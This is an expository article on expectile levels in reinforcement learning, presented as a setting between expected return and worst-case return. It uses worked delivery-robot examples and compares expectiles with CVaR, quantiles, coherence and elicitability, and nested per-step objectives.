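# Expectile levels as a setting between expected return and worst-case return in robust policy learning

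## Average return, worst-case return and the expectile

An expectile is a number that summarises a probability distribution, as a mean or median does, but with an adjustable level between 0 and 1. At level 1/2 it equals the mean, and as the level falls towards 0 it approaches the distribution's lowest possible value. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act from the rewards its actions bring. Practitioners usually train it for the average result or, where safety or an opponent is the concern, for the worst one. Training on an expectile with a level below 1/2 gives an objective between the two.

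### Policies, returns and the value recursion

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, or state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and gives a number, the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards that a policy collects in one run, called an episode. Many methods discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so discounting favours the quicker route.

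A delivery robot can take a road or a narrow bridge. The road has a time penalty of 5 and always leads to a delivery worth 11, so its return is 6 on every trip. Crossing the bridge has a penalty of only 1. With probability 0.9, the robot gets across and makes the delivery, for a return of 10. With probability 0.1, it slides into the river and receives a further penalty of 19, for a return of −20. The average return of the bridge is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.

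The same 7 comes out if one works a step at a time. The return from any step on is the reward at that step plus the discounted return from the next step on. Taking averages on both sides gives the Bellman equation:

value of an action = reward now + γ × average value of what comes next

Here "value" means the average return that follows. For the bridge, with γ = 1, the equation gives −1 + (0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × (−19)) = −1 + 8 = 7. Averaging the returns directly would be simpler for a single fork, but the equation is very useful in a task of a thousand steps because a learner can use its estimate for the next state to correct its estimate for the current one, without waiting for the episode to end.

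Outside textbook examples, the robot has no table of probabilities and has to learn the values from experience. The function that estimates them, usually a neural network, is called the critic. *SMAC* (2026) describes the standard training method, which adjusts the critic to minimize the average squared difference between its prediction and a target, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Suppose the training data contains many bridge crossings, nine with a target of 10 for each one with a target of −20. The single prediction with the smallest average squared error is 7, the mean of the targets. The critic therefore learns an average because it is trained on squared error, and expectile methods change that error.

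A policy can learn online, gathering new episodes by acting as it learns, or offline, using only a fixed set of transitions collected beforehand. *A Tutorial* (2025) explains the offline setting for newcomers.

### The mean and the minimum as objectives

The usual goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Murphy treats this as an instance of the maximum expected utility principle, the standard rule of decision theory. Under that rule, the robot takes the bridge because the bridge has an expected return of 7 and the alternative has 6.

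The expected return accounts for the river, since the risk of a slide lowers the value of the bridge from 10 to 7. But a bridge that returned exactly 7 every time would rank equally, and in some uses that seems wrong. *R2L* (2025) repeats the common complaint that the expected return ignores how much outcomes vary. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical treatment policy, which should work well across patients on average and also keep any single patient from a disastrous outcome.

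Maximising the average return works as long as the rewards reflect how bad disasters are and the learner's probabilities are about right. If losing the robot is worse than −20, the designer should correct that reward and can keep using the average. Getting the probabilities right is harder because, as Löhr and colleagues note, estimates are least reliable for the small probabilities of severe outcomes. In the example, if the true chance of a slide is 15 per cent and the robot estimates 10, the bridge's expected return is actually 5.5, and the road was the better choice even on average.

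The rival objective is to make the lowest return as high as possible, which depends on what the lowest is taken over. Over every chance outcome, the bridge scores −20 and the road 6. Robust reinforcement learning mostly uses a milder version, which takes the lowest over an uncertainty set, a set of probability models of the environment. *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a max-min problem of finding the policy whose value is highest under the worst model in the set. The value under each model is an average over chance outcomes. If engineers know only that the robot slides in 5 to 30 per cent of crossings, the bridge's worst-case return in this sense is 1, its average at 30 per cent.

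An adversary is an opponent or disturbance that acts to lower the policy's return. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), the adversary shifts what the policy observes at each step, within a fixed budget. The worst-case return is the average return under the most damaging shifts, and even small shifts can lower the return a lot. I would expect most people to accept the worst-case return as the right measure here if the robot's record of slides came from days when nobody was deliberately icing the bridge.

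 Frequencies from a calm record say little about how often the event will occur once somebody is choosing it.

When nobody is choosing the outcome, maximising the minimum can give up a lot of average return because it ignores probability. If the chance of a slide falls to one in a million, the bridge averages 9.99997, but its lowest return is still −20. A robot that maximises the minimum therefore still takes the road, giving up nearly 4 points a trip on average. Löhr and colleagues call the rule behind this choice, Abraham Wald's minimax, the most pessimistic rule at the level of outcomes. An uncertainty set makes it less pessimistic, but someone has to choose the set's size. Finding the best robust policy is also NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, according to *ADARL* (2025), so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

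Risk-averse agents generally give up some average return, as Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss*. Several methods let a designer control how much. Andam and colleagues study methods that add a robustness term to the training objective with a weight λ. Practitioners usually find λ by trying many values, but Andam and colleagues raise it during training whenever the policy breaks a robustness constraint and lower it otherwise. Another method uses conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction of outcomes. CVaR equals the mean when the fraction includes all outcomes and approaches the worst outcome as the fraction shrinks. The expectile also ranges from the mean to the worst outcome, and it is based on the squared error that critics already use.

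### Definition of the expectile

Let X be the return, which varies by chance, and write (x)₊ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The expectile of X at level α is the number m that minimises

E[α(X − m)₊² + (1 − α)(m − X)₊²]

The first term covers returns above m and the second covers returns below it. This is squared error with a weight that depends on whether the return is above or below m.

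At α = 1/2 the two weights are equal, and the expression is half the mean squared error, E[(X − m)²]/2. This equals half the variance of X plus half the squared distance from m to the mean. Only the second term depends on m, and it is zero when m is the mean.

Now set α = 1/4, so that misses below m carry weight 3/4 and misses above carry 1/4. Start with m at 7, the mean return of the bridge. Lowering m a little shrinks the gap to −20, which weighs heavily, and widens the gap to 10, which weighs less, so the total falls. As m goes on falling the lower gap keeps shrinking and the upper one keeps growing, and at some point there is nothing more to gain. Setting the derivative to zero shows where:

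α E[(X − m)₊] = (1 − α) E[(m − X)₊]

For the bridge, the two sides are equal at m = 2.5. The upper side is 1/4 × 0.9 × 7.5 = 1.6875, and the lower side is 3/4 × 0.1 × 22.5 = 1.6875. The road has an expectile of 6 at every level because its return never varies. A robot that maximises the expectile at level 1/4 therefore takes the road, while one that maximises the mean takes the bridge.

*Integrated expectile-based measures of inequality* (2026) defines the expectile by the balance equation because the equation makes sense whenever X has a finite mean, even if its variance is infinite. Daouia, Stupfler and Usseglio-Carleve (2023) state in *An expectile computation cookbook* that, when the mean is finite, each level strictly between 0 and 1 has exactly one expectile.

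An expectile can also be read in terms of probabilities. Philipps (2022), in *Interpreting Expectiles*, describes it as the value that would be the mean if outcomes on one side of it were more likely than they are. For a low level, these are the outcomes below the expectile. In the bridge example, the expectile of 2.5 is the average return the bridge would have if the odds of a slide were tripled, so that a slide happened on one crossing in four.

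A quantile is defined in the same way, but with absolute distances instead of squared ones, and it depends only on how often returns fall on either side of it. The 0.25-quantile of the bridge's return is 10 however bad a slide is, whereas the 0.25-expectile falls as the slide gets worse.

Expectiles attract interest partly because they can be both elicitable and coherent. A statistic is elicitable if it minimises some average loss, which is convenient for a critic that learns by minimising a loss over samples. A risk measure is coherent if it satisfies a short list of axioms, including that the risk of two positions combined is never larger than the sum of their separate risks. *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (Patel, Gupte and colleagues, 2026) cites the result that expectiles are the only coherent risk measures that are also elicitable. On returns, an expectile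 is coherent only at a level of 1/2 or less. CVaR is coherent but is not an expectile, so it is not elicitable on its own, and methods that train on it need an extra step, such as estimating a threshold alongside it.

### Origin in asymmetric least squares

Expectiles come from econometrics. In 1976 Dennis Aigner, Takeshi Amemiya and Dale Poirier published a method for estimating production frontiers, the largest outputs that firms can get from given inputs. A least-squares line through the firms' outputs is too low for this purpose because it tracks the average firm, and a line drawn above every firm can be moved by a single bad measurement. In *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*, Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977) describe the 1976 proposal, which gives errors above and below the line different spreads. A parameter controls the spreads, yielding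 the average function at 1/2 and the full frontier at 1. The robot's designer faces a similar choice between the average return and the minimum return.

Powell and Newey (1987) later gave the general treatment in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*. They fitted regression lines by weighting squared errors above the line differently from those below it. The resulting estimators behave much like regression quantiles and are far easier to calculate. Powell and Newey wanted them for testing whether the errors in a regression have constant spread and a symmetric distribution. According to *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017), they also coined the word "expectile", which reflects the similarity to both expectations and quantiles.

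Sources differ on who deserves the credit. Schulze Waltrup, Sobotka and colleagues (2015), in *Expectile and quantile regression*, attribute the asymmetric squared loss to both papers. Philipps (2022), in *The MLE of Aigner, Amemiya, and Poirier is not the expectile MLE*, compares the statistical models behind the two papers and concludes that their resemblance is superficial and that the 1976 estimator does not estimate expectiles. He still gives both papers some of the credit.

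The idea spread slowly. Schulze Waltrup and colleagues counted about 100 citations of the 1987 paper by November 2013, against about 1,850 for the 1978 paper that introduced quantile regression. They attribute the difference to the expectile's lack of an intuitive interpretation. Clavier and colleagues, however, call the expectile level easier to interpret and to choose than the penalty weights in other robust methods. The two judgements are compatible. A quantile level is easier to interpret than an expectile level because it is simply a frequency, but a penalty weight is usually harder to interpret than either.

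### Levels on returns and levels on costs

Expectile levels here apply to returns, where higher is better. A lower expectile (α below 1/2) gives a pessimistic value for the return, and an upper expectile (α above 1/2) gives an optimistic one. Clavier and colleagues use the same convention.

In papers that work with costs or losses, the level runs in the opposite direction. Changing the sign of X puts every outcome that was above m below −m, so the two weights swap, and the α-expectile of −X is minus the (1 − α)-expectile of X. A level of 0.9 on costs therefore corresponds to a level of 0.1 on returns.

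Patel and colleagues work with costs, so in their paper levels above 0.5 are the cautious ones. Their example is a short series of choices between a riskier action, with an average cost of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a steadier action, with an average cost of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. With two decisions left, taking the steadier action both times beats taking the riskier one both times at levels of about 0.77 and above, which correspond to levels of about 0.23 and below for returns. Using 0.77 in a program that works with returns would therefore produce a risk-seeking policy.

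A paper can also use a high level without using costs. Implicit Q-learning, which learns from recorded data, applies an upper expectile to the values of the available actions to approximate the highest value. Its objective is still the ordinary expected return.

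## What a given level does to a set of returns

How close a low expectile is to the lowest return depends on both the level and the returns, and mainly on how likely bad returns are. A level of 0.1 can be very cautious for one policy and hardly cautious for another.

### The balance condition

The expectile m of a return X at level α satisfies the balance condition from the definition:

αE[(X − m)₊] = (1 − α)E[(m − X)₊]

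Here E[(X − m)₊] is the average excess over m, with returns below m counting as zero, and E[(m − X)₊] is the average shortfall.

Only one m satisfies this condition. When m rises by 1, each return loses some excess, gains some shortfall, or both, and the two changes add up to 1. The left side minus the right side therefore falls by at least the smaller of α and 1 − α, so it crosses zero exactly once. *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains this proof and one that the expectile never falls when the level rises.

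Dividing both sides gives a ratio:

average excess / average shortfall = (1 − α)/α

The right-hand side, written β, is the odds multiplier. It is 1 at a level of 0.5, 4 at 0.2, 9 at 0.1 and 99 at 0.01.

Bellini (2019) explains in *Financial applications of expectiles* that a quantile fixes the ratio between the probabilities of landing above and below it, while an expectile fixes the ratio between the average gain and the average loss. The two can differ a lot at the same level. For a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the 0.05-quantile is −1.64 and the 0.05-expectile is −1.14.

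### Raising the odds of the bad outcome

Suppose a policy has only two possible returns, a bad one b with probability p and a good one g with probability 1 − p. The expectile lies between them, so the balance condition becomes α(1 − p)(g − m) = (1 − α)p(m − b). Solving for m gives

m = [(1 − p)g + βpb] / [(1 − p) + βp]

The expectile is the mean return when the odds of the bad outcome are βp : (1 − p) instead of p : (1 − p).

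A policy that returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1 has failure odds of 1 to 9. At level 0.5 the odds are unchanged, and the expectile is the mean, 9. At level 0.2 the odds become 4 to 9, and the expectile is 6.9. At level 0.1 the odds are even, and the expectile is 5. At level 0.01 the odds become 11 to 1, and the expectile is 0.83.

If failure has a probability of 0.01, its odds start at 1 to 99. Level 0.1 raises them to just 9 to 99, and they become even only at level 0.01. The table also includes a policy whose return is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. *Expectiles In Risk Averse Stochastic Programming and Dynamic Optimization* (Lakshmanan and Pichler, 2023) gives the formula used for this policy.

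| Level | Odds multiplier | 10, or 0 with probability 0.1 | 10, or 0 with probability 0.01 | Anywhere from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 9 | 9.9 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 5 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.83 | 5 | 0.91 |

For a gamble with two outcomes, the expectile is halfway between them when the level equals the probability of the worse one. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to measure how cautious a person is. If someone is indifferent between a bet with a 0.2 chance of losing and getting the midpoint of its prizes for certain, their level is 0.2, provided the prizes are measured by their worth to that person. The paper also shows that expectiles are equivalent to disappointment aversion, Faruk Gul's 1991 theory in which people judge a gamble's results against the value they had put on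 the gamble beforehand.

When there are more than two outcomes, every return below m gets the extra weight. Which returns lie below m depends on m itself, so we have to find m by trial. Suppose the returns 0, 4, 6, 10 and 10 are equally likely and the level is 0.2. The mean is 6, so we can start by giving 0 and 4 a weight of 4 each and the other returns a weight of 1. The weighted mean is then 42/11, or about 3.8. This is less than 4, so the return of 4 should not get the extra weight. With the extra weight on 0 alone, the weighted mean is 30/8 = 3.75, which is consistent because only 0 lies below it. The return of 4 therefore counts as a good result at this level, even though it is below the ordinary mean.

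### How close a level comes to the minimum

The balance condition also shows how fast the expectile of a bounded return approaches the minimum as the level goes to 0. The average shortfall is at least the probability of the minimum times the distance from m down to the minimum, since the minimum alone contributes that much. The average excess is at most the range, the difference between the highest and lowest returns. Together these give

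m − minimum ≤ [α/(1 − α)] × range / (probability of the minimum)

For the policy that fails one time in ten, a level of 0.01 guarantees an expectile within 1.01 of the minimum, and the actual distance is 0.83. For the policy that fails one time in a hundred, the same bound is 10.1, which is useless because it exceeds the whole range of returns. To guarantee a distance of about 1, the level would have to be near 0.001 for that policy, and near one ten-millionth for a policy that fails one time in a million. Expectiles at levels this low are also hard to estimate from samples.

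If the minimum has no probability of its own, the expectile approaches it more slowly as the level falls. In the last column of the table, fewer returns lie between 0 and m as m falls, and the expectile shrinks roughly with the square root of the level. Dividing the level by 100 divides the expectile by about ten. A normally distributed return has no minimum, so its expectile falls without limit as the level approaches 0.

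Likewise, as the level approaches 1, the expectile approaches the maximum. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* and use the upper expectile to approximate the maximum, with a level of 0.9 in their main experiments. The accuracy of this approximation depends on the shape of the distribution. For normally distributed values, the 0.9-expectile is only 0.86 standard deviations above the mean.

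If every return doubles, the expectile at a given level doubles, and if every return rises by 3, the expectile rises by 3. A designer can therefore rescale the rewards without finding a new level. But a level that worked in one task may have almost no effect in another where failures are ten times rarer, even if the rewards are on the same scale.

### The expectile as a worst case over models

A low expectile is a worst-case return, in the sense of a lowest average over an uncertainty set. If P is a probability model of the returns, another model Q can make some outcomes more likely and others less likely by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its own factor, the density ratio. For levels up to 1/2, the expectile is the lowest mean return over all models Q whose largest factor is at most β times the smallest (Delbaen, 2013, *A Remark on the Structure of Expectiles*).

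The proof is short. Let a be the smallest factor. Under Q, returns above m have at least a times their original probability, and returns below m have at most βa times theirs. The mean of X − m under Q is therefore at least

aE[(X − m)₊] − βaE[(m − X)₊]

which is zero by the balance condition. So no model in the set has a mean below m. The model with factor a above m and βa below it has a mean of exactly m, and this is the same reweighting as in the two-outcome formula.

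Bellini and colleagues describe the set as a game against a hostile Nature that can pick any one event and multiply its odds by β. A designer can use this to turn doubt about probabilities into a level. In the bridge example, the robot slid into the river in 10 per cent of crossings, and the engineers were sure only that the true figure was between 5 and 30 per cent. Going from 10 to 30 per cent changes the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, so β is 27/7, or about 3.9. The matching level, 1/(1 + β), is about 0.21. At that level, the expectile of the bridge is 1, equal to its worst-case return over the engineers' range.

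The match is exact because the bridge has only two outcomes. With more outcomes, the set also contains models that raise the odds of events whose probability the engineers know well, such as the roll of a die. The expectile is then more pessimistic than the engineers' doubts justify.

In another respect, the set may be too small. Multiplying zero by any factor gives zero, so an event that never occurs under P never occurs under any Q, and no level above 0 protects a policy against it. Even if slides do occur under P, an adversary who ices the bridge can raise the odds of one by far more than β. If the robot then slides on every crossing, no finite multiplier covers the change.

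### The mean, the tail and CVaR

The expectile is also a mixture of two averages. For any m, the average excess minus the average shortfall equals E[X] − m. The balance condition makes the excess β times the shortfall, so

E[X] − m = (β − 1)E[(m − X)₊]

The average shortfall is P(X < m) times the distance from m down to the mean of the returns below m. Substituting this and solving for m gives

m = γE[X] + (1 − γ) × (mean of returns below m), with γ = 1/(1 + (β − 1)P(X < m))

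For the policy that fails one time in ten, level 0.1 gives γ = 1/(1 + 8 × 0.1) = 0.56. The mean of the returns below m is 0, so the expectile is 0.56 × 9 = 5, as before. At level 0.01, γ drops to 0.09.

The overall mean keeps some weight at any level above 0. Bellini lists this dependence on the whole distribution, rather than on the bad tail alone, among the main criticisms of expectiles in finance. Suppose the successful return rises from 10 to 20 while failures stay equally frequent and severe. The expectile at level 0.1 then rises from 5 to 10. Whether this is a flaw depends on the task. A larger profit may compensate an investor for an occasional loss, but a pedestrian who is hit gets no compensation from a faster delivery. Lowering the level only reduces the influence of the upside, so in a case like the pedestrian's the designer needs to put a realistic penalty on the accident or limit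 its probability directly.

CVaR, the average of the worst fraction of outcomes, does not depend on the upside in this way. In the example, CVaR at a fraction of 0.1 is 0 whether success pays 10 or 20, because the worst tenth of outcomes is all failures. The expectile at 0.1 is 5 when success pays 10. With the same payoff and a level of 0.2, half of the worst fifth are failures, so CVaR is 5, while the expectile is 6.9. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (Fan, Qi and Xu, 2025) uses CVaR to choose policies by the average welfare of the worst-off fraction of a population, so gains to everyone else do not count.

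CVaR is always more pessimistic than the expectile at the same level, unless the returns never vary. *Relative Bound and Asymptotic Comparison of Expectile with Respect to Expected Shortfall* (2019) gives a bound on the gap between them. Converted from losses to returns, the bound limits the expectile at level α to at most (1 − 2α)/(1 − α) of the distance from the mean to the CVaR. This share is 8/9 at level 0.1 and 3/4 at level 0.2. In the example at 0.1, the expectile covers 4/9 of the distance.

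It is fairer to compare the expectile at level α with CVaR at the fraction α/(1 − α). Lakshmanan and Pichler prove that the expectile is at least this CVaR and at most a weighted average of this CVaR and the mean, and that the constants in these bounds cannot be improved. For level 0.1, the fraction is 1/9, and the weighted average puts about 53 per cent on the mean and 47 per cent on CVaR. In the example, the expectile must therefore lie between 1 and 5.24.

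No fixed conversion can be exact, because the size of the tail in the mixture formula depends on the returns. At level 0.1, the tail contains a tenth of the outcomes in the example, but a quarter of the outcomes when the return is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10. For any fraction q, one can mix the mean with the CVaR at q, giving the mean a weight of 1/(1 + (β − 1)q). *Coherence and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2013) shows that the expectile is the lowest value this mixture takes over all q, so the tail in the formula is the most pessimistic one available.

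### Coherence

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, state the axioms of coherence for returns. If one policy returns at least as much as another in every case, its value must be at least as high. Adding a fixed amount to every return must add that amount to the value, and multiplying every return by a positive number must multiply the value by it. The value of a weighted average of two returns must be at least the same weighted average of their values. Given the scaling rule, this is equivalent to requiring the value of a sum to be at least the sum of the values, so combining two activities never makes them look riskier.

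Quantiles break the rule that the value of a total must be at least the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose two robots work independently, each returning 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The 0.15-quantile of each robot's return is 10, because each fails only 10 per cent of the time. But at least one of the two fails 19 per cent of the time, so the 0.15-quantile of their total is 10, not 20. The 0.15-expectile satisfies the rule, since it is 6.1 for each robot and 14 for the pair, which is more than twice 6.1.

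The worst-case form explains why the sum of the two robots' expectiles cannot exceed the expectile of their total return. The expectile of the total is its mean under the model in the set that is worst for the total, while each robot's own expectile uses the model that is worst for that robot. Above level 1/2, the expectile is a maximum over models instead of a minimum and the inequality reverses, so only levels up to 1/2 are coherent for returns.

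Bellini mentions a further criticism, that expectiles can reward combining returns that don't offset each other. Suppose three states are equally likely and one policy returns 0, 6 and 6 in them while another returns 0, 0 and 6. The two returns never move in opposite directions. At level 1/4 their expectiles are 2.4 and 0.86, which sum to 3.26, but the expectile of the total return (0, 6 and 12) is 3.6. For returns that rise and fall together, the CVaR of the total equals the sum of the separate CVaRs.

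### Elicitability and learning from samples

Elicitability matters more for training, because a statistic that minimises an average loss can be learned one sample at a time. The algorithm keeps an estimate m and, after each new return x, moves m towards x by a small fraction of the distance between them. It multiplies this step by α if x is above m and by 1 − α if x is below. The upward and downward moves cancel on average exactly when m satisfies the balance condition.

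In the example at level 0.1, suppose the estimate is 5. Out of ten typical returns, nine are 10, and each pulls the estimate up in proportion to 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, for a total of 4.5. The one failure pulls it down in proportion to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the two cancel. Bellini and colleagues prove that this rule converges to the expectile with probability 1 when the samples are independent and bounded, provided that the steps shrink so that their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite.

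The same loss can train a neural network. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) notes that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, gets unbiased gradients from it, meaning that a random batch of data moves the network in the right direction on average. But if the targets come from the Bellman equation, the critic applies the expectile at every time step, which is not the same as taking the expectile of the total return.

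CVaR does not have a loss of this kind. If CVaR minimised some average loss, then for two policies with a CVaR of 5, the number 5 would minimise the average loss of each. It would also minimise the average loss of a coin toss between them, which is the average of the two losses, so the coin toss would have a CVaR of 5 too. This fails for a policy that always returns 5 and another that returns 10 with probability 3/4 and 0 with probability 1/4. At a fraction of 1/2, both have a CVaR of 5, but if a coin toss decides which one to follow, the worst half of the outcomes contains one 0 for every three 5s, and the CVaR is 3.75. If two policies have the same expectile at a given level, a coin toss between them has that expectile too, because a number that satisfies the balance condition for two distributions also satisfies it for any mixture of them.

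Ziegel proves that the minimum is not elicitable either. If the possible returns are 0 and 10, the minimum is 0 however rare the 0 is. But as the probability of 0 shrinks, the average loss approaches that of a certain return of 10, for which the best estimate must be 10. A critic therefore cannot learn the exact minimum by minimising an average loss over samples, but it can learn an expectile at a low level this way.

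CVaR can still be learned, but less conveniently. CVaR and the quantile at its threshold are elicitable as a pair, but Luo and Delage point out that the joint loss is not convex and that its gradients can make training unstable. They instead estimate the quantile with a fast learning rate and use that estimate to update the CVaR more slowly. This requires learning a second function and setting a second learning rate.

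### Switching levels

The expectile changes smoothly with the level, but the choice between two policies switches abruptly. Suppose the policy that fails one time in ten is compared with a sure return of 6. The risky policy has an expectile of 9/(0.9 + 0.1β), which equals 6 when β = 6, so the switching level is 1/7. The risky policy has the higher expectile at levels from 1/2 down to just above 1/7, and the sure return has the higher expectile below that. Someone who tried levels of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would see no change in behaviour and might conclude that the setting had no effect.

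When one option is a sure return c, the balance condition gives the switching level directly, with no need to compute an expectile:

switching level = (average shortfall below c) / (average shortfall below c + average excess over c)

For c = 6, the average shortfall is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 and the average excess is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the level is 0.6/(0.6 + 3.6) = 1/7. Bellini applies this formula to stock options, taking the two averages from the market prices of puts and calls. Investors also know the ratio of excess to shortfall as the Omega ratio, according to *Portfolio Optimization with Expectile and Omega Functions* (2019).

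In the road-and-bridge example, the sure alternative is again 6. The bridge's average shortfall is 0.1 × 26 = 2.6 and its average excess is 3.6, so a robot takes the road at levels below about 0.42. If the chance of a slide is one in a million, the switching level drops to about 0.0000065. A robot with a level of 0.01 would then still cross the bridge, which seems right if that probability is reliable.

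Randomising between two policies does not make the switch from one to the other gradual. The expectile of a random mixture always lies between the expectiles of the two policies, a property that Bellini and colleagues discuss as betweenness. At the level where the two expectiles are equal, all mixtures are equally good, and at any other level one of the two pure policies is better than any mixture. Behaviour can change gradually with the level only when the policies themselves form a continuous range, such as all possible driving speeds.

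In the chain of decisions in Patel and colleagues, each action's reward is normally distributed, so the total return is normal as well. The expectile of a normal distribution is its mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation, and the multiple depends only on the level. With two decisions left and a discount factor of 0.9, taking the riskier action twice gives a mean return of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.35, while taking the steadier action twice gives a mean return of −0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.54. The choice switches from the riskier pair to the steadier one when the level falls below about 0.23, because the expectile is then more than about 0.47 standard deviations below the mean.

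In this example, taking one risky and one steady action is not the best plan at any level, so the best plan switches directly from two risky actions to two steady ones as the level changes.

### Intermediate levels and the trade-off between mean and minimum

It is tempting to think of the level as a dial that gives up some mean in exchange for a better minimum. The two ends of the range do work like this, but the levels in between need not. Consider these two policies:

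- The steady policy returns 4.9 with probability 0.99 and 0 with probability 0.01. Its mean is 4.85 and its minimum is 0.
- The volatile policy returns 9.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. Its mean is 5 and its minimum is 0.1.

The volatile policy has both the higher mean and the higher minimum, so any weighted average of the two is also higher for that policy. At level 0.2, though, its expectile is 2.06, while the steady policy's is 4.71. This level multiplies the odds of a return below the expectile by 4, which raises a probability of 0.01 only to about 0.04 but raises an even chance of a very low return to 0.8.

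The volatile policy ranks higher at level 1/2, lower at every level between about 0.48 and 0.0002, and higher again below that. Two policies can therefore have more than one switching level, and a policy that becomes the lower-ranked one as the level decreases can become the higher-ranked one again at a still lower level.

Preferring the steady policy at level 0.2 is reasonable. Most people who care about bad results would rather get 4.9 almost every time than 0.1 half the time, and neither the mean nor the minimum reflects how often a low return occurs. If researchers train policies at several levels and report only the mean and the lowest return, a policy trained at 0.2 can therefore score worse on both measures even though it maximises its own objective.

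## Deciding what the expectile is taken over

The meaning of an expectile level depends on which numbers the expectile is taken over, so the designer has to choose them first. A delivery robot's return can vary because of luck when it crosses a bridge, because some winters are icier than others, or because somebody is tampering with the bridge. The designer can be cautious about one of these and average over the rest, so two programs that both use a level of 0.1 may optimize quite different objectives.

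### Episodes, next states, replies and environments

The table lists the usual choices, with the meaning of the two ends of the range for each.

| What varies | Level 1/2 (average) | Level near 0 (worst case) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-episode returns | Expected return | Lowest return of any possible episode |
| Next states, at each step | Expected return | Return when every step leads to the worst possible next state |
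| An adversary's replies | Expected return against replies at some reference frequency | Expected return against the most damaging reply that has any reference probability |
| Environments with different parameters | Average of the environments' expected returns | Lowest expected return of any environment |

The last two rows assume that the designer averages over chance first. Suppose the robot slides in 5 per cent of crossings in mild winters and 30 per cent in hard ones. Its average return on the bridge is 8.5 in a mild winter and 1 in a hard one. A level near 0 gives a value near 1 when applied to the average returns for the winters, but near −20 when applied to the returns from single crossings.

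The same issue arises with an adversary. If an opponent replies and chance then determines the outcome, the designer can average over chance for each reply, then take the expectile over the replies. A critic trained on raw outcomes doesn't average over chance first, so an unlucky outcome lowers its estimate just as a hostile reply would.

For a deterministic policy, the first two rows match at both ends of the range but differ at every useful level in between, often by a lot.

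### One expectile per episode or one per step

The expectile can be taken once, over the distribution of whole-episode returns, or at every step inside the value recursion, which gives a nested expectile. Many papers call the first kind of objective static and the second dynamic.

An episode of ten independent steps, each giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, has a mean return of 9 without discounting. At level 0.1, the odds multiplier of 9 makes the odds of a failed step even, so a single step has an expectile of 0.5. The nested calculation works back from the last step and adds 0.5 at each one, which gives a value of 5.

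The expectile of the total return is about 8.1. The average excess over 8.1 is about 1.01 and the average shortfall is about 0.112, which gives the required ratio of 9. The expectile of the total is much closer to the mean than the nested value is, because good and bad steps partly cancel within an episode and the nested version doesn't account for this. With a hundred steps, the mean is 90, the nested value is 50 and the expectile of the total is about 87. Lowering the expectile of the ten-step total to 5 would require a level of about 0.00004.

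The worst-case form of the expectile explains the gap. When the expectile is taken over the total return, the worst-case model can change the odds between any two whole episodes by a factor of at most 9. The nested version allows a factor of 9 at every step, and these factors multiply. Over ten steps, the odds of ten failures against ten successes can rise by a factor of 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion.

For a policy that does not randomise, the nested value is never above the expectile of the total at the same level below 1/2. A model that changes the odds between whole episodes by a factor of at most 9 also changes the odds between next states by at most 9, because the factor for a next state is an average over the episodes that pass through it. The nested version therefore takes its minimum over a larger set of models.

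The two values are the same when an episode contains only one chance event, as in the bridge example. With more than one, the nested value depends on when the results become known. Suppose a robot earns 10 if it passes two independent checks, each with probability 0.9, and nothing otherwise. It earns 10 with probability 0.81, so the expectile of its return at level 0.1 is 3.2. If it learns both results together, the nested value is also 3.2. If it learns them one after the other, its value after passing the first check is 5, and the nested value at the start is 2.5, although the distribution of returns is the same.

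The length of a step matters for the same reason. If a designer splits each step of a random walk into four and keeps the level fixed, the total reduction for risk roughly doubles. Lakshmanan and Pichler avoid this by moving the level towards 1/2 as steps get shorter, keeping its distance from 1/2 proportional to the square root of the step length. The reduction then grows in proportion to elapsed time, whatever the step length. Under their rule, a level of 0.4 becomes 0.45 when steps are a quarter as long. A designer who copies a level unchanged from a robot that acts ten times a second to one that acts forty times a second can expect much more cautious behaviour.

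### Recursion and memory

Given these oddities, the main reason to use the nested version is that it keeps the Bellman equation. With a known reward, the equation becomes

value of an action = reward now + γ × expectile of the next state's value

Delage (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*, derives this form from a few properties of the expectile. Since the expectile shifts and scales with the outcomes, rewards already received and the discount factor can be moved outside the inner expressions. Raising the value of a next state never lowers the expectile, so the best plan now includes the best plan from each next state. The learner can therefore work backwards from the end of the episode, as it does with averages.

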